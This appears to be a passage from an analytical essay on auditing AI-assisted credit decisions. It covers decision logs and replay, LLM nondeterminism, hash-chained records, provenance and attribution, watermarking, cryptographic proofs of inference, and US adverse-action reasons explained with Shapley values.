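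A reliable replay also needs the data values as they were on the day of the decision. Suppose the log contains only a reference to the credit report, and the auditor downloads a fresh copy a year later. The oldest account is now 26 months old, so the history is no longer short, and the inquiries are more than six months old. Only the 3 points for the late payment remain, so the model approves.

A model may also be unavailable. A lender that stores its own points table can keep every version cheaply, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to keep old versions available. Once the vendor retires a version, the lender can still show what that version returned but can't run it again.

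Language models add a further difficulty, because the same input can produce different outputs even when the operator turns off deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers during long calculations, so the order of additions can affect the result. If every step is rounded to a whole number, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change this order. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may then differ.

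Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and set the model to always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of one). The server returned 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

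After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of them took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original calculations. Exact replay is therefore possible for language models, but someone has to set up the server for it before the decision, and a lender using a vendor's model usually can't do that.

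Changing the hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The accuracy of one reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Small differences have more opportunities to grow when the reasoning is long.

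If a replay of the points table returns anything except 9.5, that is a sign that something is wrong. But a language model on an ordinary server may give a different output on replay just because the server was busier on the day of the decision. The lender should therefore log the model's complete output at the time. For example, if a language model reads applicants' bank letters and fills in the age of their oldest account, a single different reading could remove 4 points from the score.

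### Showing that nobody changed the log

A log is weak evidence if the lender could have edited it after receiving a complaint. A hash chain can make later edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)
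hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

If someone changes the utilisation in entry 1 from 71% to 91%, hash 1 no longer matches. If they recompute hash 1, hash 2 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain. But a lender that controls the whole log can recompute every hash and present a consistent forgery, so the chain needs an anchor outside the lender's control.

Each night the lender sends its latest hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result, creating a signed time stamp. The service never sees applicants' data. If the lender later changes an entry made before then, the log will no longer match the signed hash. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a qualified time stamp carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since.

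This does not prove that the log is accurate or complete. The late payment may have been someone else's from the start, in which case the chain preserves the mistake. An event that the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain. With nightly stamps, an employee could alter that day's entry at six in the evening without detection. The stamp proves that the entry existed by midnight, but not that the refusal happened at 14:02 or that version 3.2 ran. Proving which version ran requires evidence about the model itself.

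CEN's European draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain guarantees neither, because it shows only that an entry, true or false, has not changed since the anchor. The lender could improve on this by giving each applicant the hash of the relevant entry with the refusal. The applicant could then prove it if the lender later changed the entry, but not that what the lender originally wrote was true.

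### Systems that act in many steps

Logging gets harder when an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps and uses outside tools, prepares the decision. For example, an agent might request the applicant's file from the credit agency, receive two files for people with similar names, and pass data from the wrong one to the scoring model, which returns 9.5. The scoring log shows no error, and a replay reproduces the score exactly, because the mistake happened before scoring.

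To find it, an investigator needs the agent's request, both files returned, the agent's choice between them and a link from that choice to the score. Engineers usually create such links by giving the whole task one identifier and recording which step started each later step. The log should also include the agent's instructions, the version of each model and any human approval. If a tool belongs to another company, some of these records may be in that company's logs.

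CEN's international draft requires logging to let an investigator connect several events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. For an agent that chooses between people's credit files, this seems clearly necessary, but a provider could still dispute feasibility where outside tools are involved.

Even a complete trail may not reveal which step went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), using failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Human annotators had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right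 only 14.2% of the time, though newer models may well do better.

To confirm that the choice of file was the decisive step in causing the refusal, an investigator would correct that choice and replay the remaining steps. The credit agency's live service may return something different by then, so the investigator would have to substitute recorded responses. But if the agent takes a different path, it may request data that nobody recorded the first time.

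### Keeping less data

The best log for a dispute contains a lot of personal information, but the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and generally forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A lender can't justify storing every bank letter forever just because one of them might matter later.

The AI Act doesn't fully settle this conflict. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. Where another law also sets a retention period, the aai-institute advises keeping logs for the longer of the two. That is sensible when the other law requires records, but the exception is also wide enough to let data protection law shorten the period.

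Removing names from the log is only a partial solution. A log without names can still show that refusals doubled in March, which may be all the provider needs for monitoring. But if the lender has destroyed the link between the log and application 48213, nobody can use the log to review the refusal of that application.

It would be better for the lender to keep technical events under a case number and store the applicant's data elsewhere, with tighter access and a deletion date based on how long a dispute remains possible. A complaint would suspend deletion for that case. The hash chain can remain intact after deletion if it contains only a fingerprint computed from the personal data combined with a long random number. The lender has to delete the random number along with the data, because otherwise someone could guess likely values and test them against the fingerprint.

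### Events and reasons

Even a perfect log records events but not the reasons for them. The entry for application 48213 contains four facts about the applicant and a score of 9.5, but it doesn't show how the facts produced the score. With a more complex model than this one, an investigator could at least start with the recorded inputs and model version and use them to run further tests on the decision.

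Logging more of the calculation would help only partly. If the system recorded that it added 4, 3 and 2.5 points, the applicant could see that the late payment added 3, but still couldn't divide the 4 points between the short history and the high utilisation.

The entry for human action has the same limit. It shows that officer 17 confirmed the refusal five minutes after the score appeared, but not whether the officer read the file carefully and agreed or just clicked a button without reading it. A note in the officer's own words would help, but the log could prove only that the officer wrote it. Similarly, the log can preserve a language model's written reasons exactly, but they may not be the actual grounds for the refusal.

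## Traceability of origin through records and proofs about data, models and content

Even an unaltered log can't prove that model 3.2 scored the refused application, and it doesn't show which past loans went into building the model. The EU AI Act spreads such questions of origin over several articles:

| Question | Duty in the AI Act | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Article 10: manage the data sets, including their origin | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
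| Where did the training data come from? | Article 53(1)(d): publish a summary of the training content | Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Which model produced this output? | No specific duty; logging under Article 12 comes closest | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
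| Did AI generate this content? | Article 50(2): mark the output | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

### Where the training data came from

Article 10 covers the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider has to deal with their origin and, for personal data, with the original purpose of collection. Annex IV then asks for the provenance of the data in the technical documentation. The artifact that fits this duty is a lineage record, which follows the data from each source to the finished data set. For the lender's model, it might contain these entries:

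1. Three banks deliver 240,000 files on loans they granted between 2019 and 2024. The vendor records the contracts and a hash of each delivery.
2. A script removes 9,000 files with no repayment history. The vendor keeps the script.
3. The vendor labels a loan as a default if any payment was more than 90 days late.
4. The vendor fits model 3.2 to the remaining 231,000 files and records a hash of the data set and of the model.

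An inspector could learn from the first entry that every file concerns a person who received a loan, so the data contain no evidence of how refused applicants would have repaid. The lineage record therefore gives the inspector a reason to ask whether the data are sufficiently representative, as Article 10 also requires.

The record depends on its author's honesty, because a hash can't reveal a file that the vendor left out before hashing. An auditor can at least refit a small model from the recorded data and see whether the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers, also called parameters) come out. Nobody can do that for a large language model at reasonable cost. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards a cryptographic substitute, a proof of training. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Large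 models learn from trillions of tokens, so a challenge of this size covers a tiny part of the training.

The applicant's own file is input to the finished model, so Article 10 does not cover it. Article 26(4) requires the bank to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. Neither article requires a history for each value, so a bank could document 231,000 old loans thoroughly and still not know which company reported the applicant's late payment.

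The public summary under Article 53(1)(d) is much less detailed. In the Commission's template, providers are asked to name their large data sets and the most heavily used tenth of the internet domains they collected text from. A newspaper may find its website on the list, but it cannot tell from the list whether a particular article was used in training. A points table is not a general-purpose model, so the lender does not have to publish such a summary. If the lender uses a language model to read applicants' bank letters, that model's provider must publish one.

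### Which training data influenced an output

Lineage shows what went into a model, but not which training examples affected a given output. Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how removing or reweighting a training example would change an output.

With a simple model, the lender can remove the example and recalculate. Suppose the model bases the penalty for a delinquency on the records of 100 past borrowers who had one, 30 of whom defaulted. Without one of the defaulters, the default rate is 29 out of 99, or 29.3%, so that borrower's file accounts for 0.7 percentage points. But if a copying error had entered that defaulter eleven times among the 100 records, removing one copy would still lower the rate by only 0.7 points, while removing all ten extra copies would lower it to 20 out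 of 90, or 22.2%.

A language model is far too expensive to retrain once for every document. Influence functions estimate the result of retraining instead:

influence of *z* on *z′* = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document, *z′* is the output in question and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L lists how much the error changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the gradients for the document and the output point in similar directions, the influence is large. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the error on the whole training set rises when the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which that error rises steeply.

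The formula assumes that training ended at an exact minimum of the error, which is rarely true of neural networks. H is also too large to compute in full for a language model. Practical methods therefore approximate the formula, and it isn't clear that they still find the right documents.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on small language models. They trained each model once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When only the model trained on the full corpus got an item right, the removed sentences were presumably the reason, so a good method should rank them near the top for that item.

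For facts such as a country's capital, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both the country and the city, and at most 26% when the model had learned from Wikipedia. The best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the result was 30%. An ordinary keyword-ranking method found the right sentences for these pronouns every time.

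Some of these apparent errors may reflect real influence. With the most consistent method, 66% of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France. Training on many mentions of "Paris" may well make a model more likely to give it as an answer. The models were also trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. Still, a method with these results would be of little help to a publisher trying to prove that a particular article caused a particular answer.

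The choice of method is another problem. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no attribution method was best on all its tasks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a copyright dispute, the publisher and the developer could each present a ranking from the method that favours their side.

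Text matching is simpler. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace searches the training data of the institute's own open models for word-for-word matches with an output. A match is easy to verify, but it shows only that the same words occur in the data, not that they caused the output. The phrase "we regret to inform you" must occur in many documents, and removing any one of them would not change the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the aim of attribution as finding causal influence rather than similar wording. Text matching also requires access to the complete training data, which most commercial developers don't provide.

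Neither Article 10 nor Article 53(1)(d) asks for attribution, so a provider can comply with both using records alone.

### Whether AI generated the content

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty now covers both old and new systems. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027, but Parliament and the Council agreed on an earlier date, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

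Providers have two main techniques. Signed metadata, for which the C2PA standard is the best-known format, works like this:

1. The software that creates an image writes a manifest, a short record of how it made the image.
2. It adds a hash of the image to the manifest and signs the result with its own key.
3. Each editing program can add a signed entry of its own.
4. The viewer's software checks the signatures and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the image without recording it, the hashes differ.

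A valid manifest shows who signed the record, but the viewer still has to trust that signer to describe the image truthfully. The greater weakness is that a manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry it over, and many websites remove it when an image is uploaded. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such metadata to eight social platforms in October 2025, only one told users that the video wasn't real.

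A statistical watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives copying. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a scheme for text in which a secret key and the preceding word determine a "green" half of the vocabulary for each next word. The model slightly favours green words, and someone with the key can count them. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, and the probability of 140 or more by chance is below one in 100 million. In a text of 20 words, the same share is 14 green words, but an unmarked text would have at least that many about 6% of the time, so a watermark is nearly useless in a two-sentence refusal.

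Paraphrasing weakens the watermark. In a later test by Kirchenbauer's group, detecting it after thorough human paraphrasing took about 800 tokens of text on average, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Deliberate attacks are more worrying. Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for under $50, an attacker could learn enough about a watermark from a model's answers to remove or forge it in more than 80% of attempts. A forged watermark can make a person's writing look AI-generated.

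The EU's guidance on marking and labelling AI-generated content is a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). It covers marking by providers and labelling by deployers, for instance of deepfakes. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). However, it is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create the presumption of conformity under Article 40.

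In lending, marks could matter in two places. If a language model writes the refusal letter, the model's provider normally has to ensure that the text carries a mark. The mark shows that AI wrote the letter, but not whether the reason given for the refusal is correct. A lender might also check applicants' payslips for marks. Finding one would suggest that AI had generated or altered the payslip, but a payslip without a mark could still have been forged with a tool that adds none, or without AI.

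### Which model produced an output

A commitment fixes a model without revealing it. The lender splits the weights file into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. If it publishes that last hash, it can't later pass off an altered model as the original. A points table has few plausible weights, so the lender should include a long random number in the hash to prevent anyone from guessing them, as it would for personal data in a log. The commitment shows that the lender had settled on a particular model by a certain date, but not that it used that model.

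A signature attaches a name to the hash. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the vendor's public key before loading the model. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool does this for all of a model's files together. The bank still has to trust that nobody has stolen the vendor's private key.

A valid signature on a stored file also can't show which file the server used on 3 March. A provider could sign every answer, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that such a receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

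Hardware attestation goes further, because the evidence comes from a chip that the provider is not supposed to be able to manipulate:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the chip hashes the software that it loads into a protected area.
3. That software hashes the model's weights before using them.
4. The client sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number prevents the provider from sending an old statement.
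5. The client checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

In a 2024 test by Zhu and colleagues, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the client has to trust the manufacturer, which according to Song means trusting its root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from things like timing or power use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Nvidia's claimed protection for the H100 doesn't cover physical attacks. This leaves a gap when the suspect owns the building where the chip is.

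### A zero-knowledge proof, using the refused loan

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The lender can prove that a committed model gives a certain output for certain inputs without revealing the model to the person checking the proof.

The loan formula is small enough to show how this works. Proof systems use whole numbers, so it helps to double the score and the refusal threshold. The score becomes 8*hu* + 6*d* + 5*q*, and the model refuses any applicant who scores above 12. This applicant has all four features and scores 19.

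1. Before any application arrives, the lender publishes a commitment to the weights 8, 6 and 5 and the threshold 12.
2. It breaks the calculation into small steps, *t* = *h* × *u* and then *s* = 8*t* + 6*d* + 5*q*. For this applicant, *t* = 1 and *s* = 19.
3. It commits to these intermediate values too, so that it cannot change them later.
4. It rewrites each step as an expression that must equal zero: *t* − *hu*, and *s* − 8*t* − 6*d* − 5*q*.
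5. A program derives a random number *r* from the commitments, so the lender can't choose it. The lender then proves that (*t* − *hu*) + *r* × (*s* − 8*t* − 6*d* − 5*q*) equals zero. A similar check covers the comparison with the threshold.

If the lender falsely claims that *t* = 0 but keeps the score at 19, the expressions become −1 and 8. Their combination, −1 + 8*r*, is zero for only one value of *r*. If *r* can take two billion values, the false claim has a one in two billion chance of passing the check, and real systems use far larger ranges. To keep the weights secret, the lender mixes random numbers into everything it reveals, in a way that still lets the check work.

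### What proofs cost for language models

For a language model, the same kind of proof must cover billions of multiplications. Qu, Sun and colleagues explain in *zkGPT* that a client might want such a proof because a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model. Their system proves GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an older system called zkLLM. Solberg (2026) describes a new system in *Sable* and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

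| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes | Solberg |

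Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes a framework that could support an even larger model, with 671 billion parameters.

Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time a fast commercial setup needs to read the prompt. The two ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

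A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices between possible next words, while a FlashProve proof checks just one token by default. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, rightly calls FlashProve a prototype.

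Both systems prove calculations made by a whole-number version of the model, while commercial services calculate with rounded decimals. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that wants to prove its answers must therefore serve the whole-number version, or some honest answers will have no valid proof.

Song's own system avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. But with its default settings, it would accept a response even if the provider had skipped just under half of the computation in a category. The system took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

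Other checks need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and detected every changed model, prompt or precision setting in its tests. The checker needs a copy of the model, so this method suits an auditor but not an applicant. *Towards Verifiable AI* has the provider commit to all intermediate values and reveal a few chosen at random. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a Llama model, while zkLLM took over six minutes to produce a proof for the same model. A single check may miss cheating, but a provider that cheats often will probably be caught.

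Even with a full proof, the checker has to trust the cryptography and the software. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol correct in the proof assistant Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it. The checker also needs to know that the published commitment belongs to the right model, for example because a regulator has recorded it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof for the refused loan would take little computation, since the formula has only a few multiplications. The lender could send the applicant the recorded inputs, the score of 9.5 and the proof. The proof would let the applicant's software confirm that the model behind the published commitment gives 9.5 for these inputs, without revealing any of the weights.

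Like a replay, though, the proof doesn't show that the inputs were correct. If the credit agency reported 91% card utilisation when the true figure was 71%, the score should have been 5.5 and the model would have approved the loan. The proof of the 9.5 score is still valid. If the agency signed its reports and the lender extended the proof to cover the signature, the proof would show that the lender used the figure it received, but that figure would still be wrong. The most useful part of the package for this applicant is probably the plain list of inputs, which needs no cryptography.

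The proof also does not show whether the rule is lawful. If the committed model added 3 points for a foreign nationality, the lender could prove that it had applied this rule exactly. If nationality were not an input, the lender could prove that too, but the model might use the applicant's postcode or language to similar effect.

Song also stresses that such a proof shows that the provider has a calculation that fits the committed model, but not which hardware performed which computation. If the lender discloses only the refusal and not the score, it could therefore decide with a secret model and run the committed one afterwards. It would have a valid proof whenever both models produce a refusal. Disclosing the exact score makes this harder, because two models will less often produce the same score than the same decision.

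### The case for requiring proofs

No general law in the EU or the United States yet requires a cryptographic proof of which model made a decision. The main argument for such a law is that outsiders could check which model was used without seeing the model itself, which would reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. Lenders often refuse to show their models because they are trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that trade secrets don't automatically override a person's right to information, but disputes about how much to reveal will continue.

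For credit decisions, this argument is weaker than it looks. An inspector with the power to examine the model can check the same thing without a proof, by replaying the decision and comparing the model's hash with the published commitment. A proof mainly helps people who are not allowed to see the model, such as the applicant. But an applicant is more likely to suffer from wrong data or an unfair rule than from a secretly exchanged model, and a certificate of mathematical correctness could make a wrong refusal seem more trustworthy.

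The argument for proofs is stronger for language models that companies rent over the internet, because the provider has a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model and the customer has almost no way to notice. But proofs for these models are still slow and cover a modified version of the model. A bank can ask its vendor for hardware attestation today, and most banks will find that sufficient.

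Demand for proofs may also come from outside consumer protection. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The parties to such limits might not trust one another's chips or inspectors, which would justify a much higher overhead.

For lending, a duty to publish a time-stamped commitment to each model version would be easier to defend. The commitment costs almost nothing, reveals nothing about the weights if the lender includes a random number, and stops the lender from showing an inspector a different model two years later. The lender would have to keep the random number along with the model, because without it nobody could match the model to its commitment.

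## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States and the use of feature attributions

A cryptographic proof can confirm that the lender's model gave the loan application a score of 9.5, but most applicants want to know what was wrong with their application. US creditors have had to answer that question since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. For complex models, banks and software vendors mostly propose using feature attributions to answer it.

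### What the notice must contain

A creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A creditor can't simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

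The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives more detail in its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. For refusals that come from a scoring system, it has four main rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the system actually scored.
- The creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
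- The creditor must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. In the loan example, "card utilisation" would be acceptable without the word "high". The lender never has to show the applicant an attribution value, so the attribution is used only to select the factors to list.

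The reasons a lender must give can depend on whether a loan officer was involved. If the lender refuses an application on the model's result alone, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the application passes the model but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Some lenders send borderline scores to an officer, and a refusal after that review needs reasons from both stages. To write a correct notice, a lender therefore needs a log entry showing who or what made the decision.

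The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who passed or only just passed, meaning those at or slightly above the minimum score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The two can disagree, as in this invented scorecard, where more points are better:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
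|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Card utilisation | 10 | 30 | 35 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on payment history and 20 short on utilisation, so utilisation ranks first among the reasons for refusal. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30 and 25, so payment history ranks first.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. The loan model has no separate points for a short history or high utilisation, only a penalty of 4 for the two together. The CFPB also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but for a model like this one, it isn't clear what the results should be similar to.

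If the creditor used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the creditor's decision, so they don't satisfy Regulation B. For example, a creditor might refuse an applicant with a fairly good score because the requested loan is too large for their income. The key factors would all concern the credit report, not the loan or the income. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the rules, the notice must also state that the credit agency didn't make the decision and can't supply the specific reasons for it.

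### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB set out how it interpreted existing law on complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample notice forms. As Shanklin and colleagues summarise the circulars, the CFPB's position was that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

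The withdrawal changes enforcement more than it changes the law. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation did not change (NCLC (2025)). The CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once without criticising the content of any of them, and said it would not prioritise enforcing them while it reviewed them. Lenders still have no exemption for models too complicated to explain, but they have less reason to expect the CFPB to check. Applicants can still sue, and their lawyers can reuse the circulars' arguments, though courts don't have to accept them.

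The regulation itself covers part of what the second circular addresses. Under the notes to the sample forms, a creditor doesn't comply by ticking a listed reason that it didn't actually use, and must change the form instead. This matters for machine learning because a model may score applicants on factors that no standard form mentions, such as how often their bank balance falls below a certain level.

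The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. The amendment removed the effects test, under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns lenders that they can still face such claims under the laws of states such as New York and Illinois. Private plaintiffs may also argue that the federal statute itself contains the test, since courts no longer have to defer to the agency's reading.

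Two organisations sued over the amendment on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The October suit challenges the removal of the effects test, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It doesn't concern the notice duty, which the amendment did not change.

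Notices can't replace the effects test. If a model penalised a neutral factor that is much more common in one ethnic group, every notice could be accurate and look harmless.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it, given that some contribute more than others. In a credit model, the factors take the place of the players, and the thing to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference applicant who would get the loan. The share of factor *k* is

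φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't contain *k*. The score v(S) is what the model returns when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in the score when *k* also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the factors in S switch before *k* if the factors switch one at a time in random order.

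In the loan example, the simplest reference is someone with none of the four features, whose score is 0. A short history changes the score only if high utilisation is already present, and it then adds 4. Four sets contain high utilisation but not short history:

| Factors that have already switched | Weight | Points that a short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 2/24 | 4 |
| High utilisation, delinquency | 2/24 | 4 |
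| High utilisation, inquiries | 2/24 | 4 |
| High utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | 6/24 | 4 |

The weights add up to 12/24, so the share of the short history is ½ × 4 = 2. The same calculation gives high utilisation a share of 2. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 in every order, so those are their shares. The four shares add up to the full 9.5.

A lender that names two reasons would therefore choose the delinquency and the inquiries. But suppose one entry in the file is wrong, and the applicant gets it corrected:

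| Corrected entry | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Recent inquiries | 7 | Refuse |
| High utilisation | 5.5 | Approve |
| Short credit history | 5.5 | Approve |

Correcting either factor named in the notice would not change the refusal, but correcting either unnamed factor would reverse it. Shanklin and colleagues raise this objection. If the credit agency had misreported the utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

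This lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors. A lender whose model uses 200 factors can't name them all, so it has to decide which reasons are "principal". Regulation B doesn't specify whether these are the factors with the largest shares of the score, as lenders assume when they use Shapley values to choose reasons, or the factors whose correction would help the applicant most.

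The second meaning has its own difficulty with the earlier applicant, who had a bankruptcy and an unpaid court judgment, either of which was enough for a refusal. Correcting only one would not change the decision, so a rule based on single corrections would list neither as a reason. The Shapley value would at least divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law leaves the treatment of joint effects open. I would add that the Shapley rule fails worst when factors matter only in combination, while the single-correction rule fails worst when each factor is enough alone.

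Other attribution methods divide the score differently. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the applicant. If it considered changes to only one feature at a time, it would give the short history 4 points and high utilisation 4 points. The total would then be 13.5, more than the score, because the joint penalty would be counted twice. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) rejects such local methods for notices because a refused applicant and an approved one may be too far apart for a single linear approximation.

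### Choosing the reference applicant

A Shapley calculation needs a value for every factor that hasn't yet switched. SHAP, the most widely used version, averages the model's output over many people's values. Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, propose Baseline Shapley instead, which takes the missing values from one reference applicant. With four factors, scoring all 2⁴ = 16 combinations gives an exact result and needs only ordinary runs of the model.

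The choice of reference can determine the reasons. Everyone in the first column below would get the loan:

| Features of the reference applicant | Their score | Share of short history | Share of high utilisation | Share of delinquency | Share of inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Short history, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| High utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
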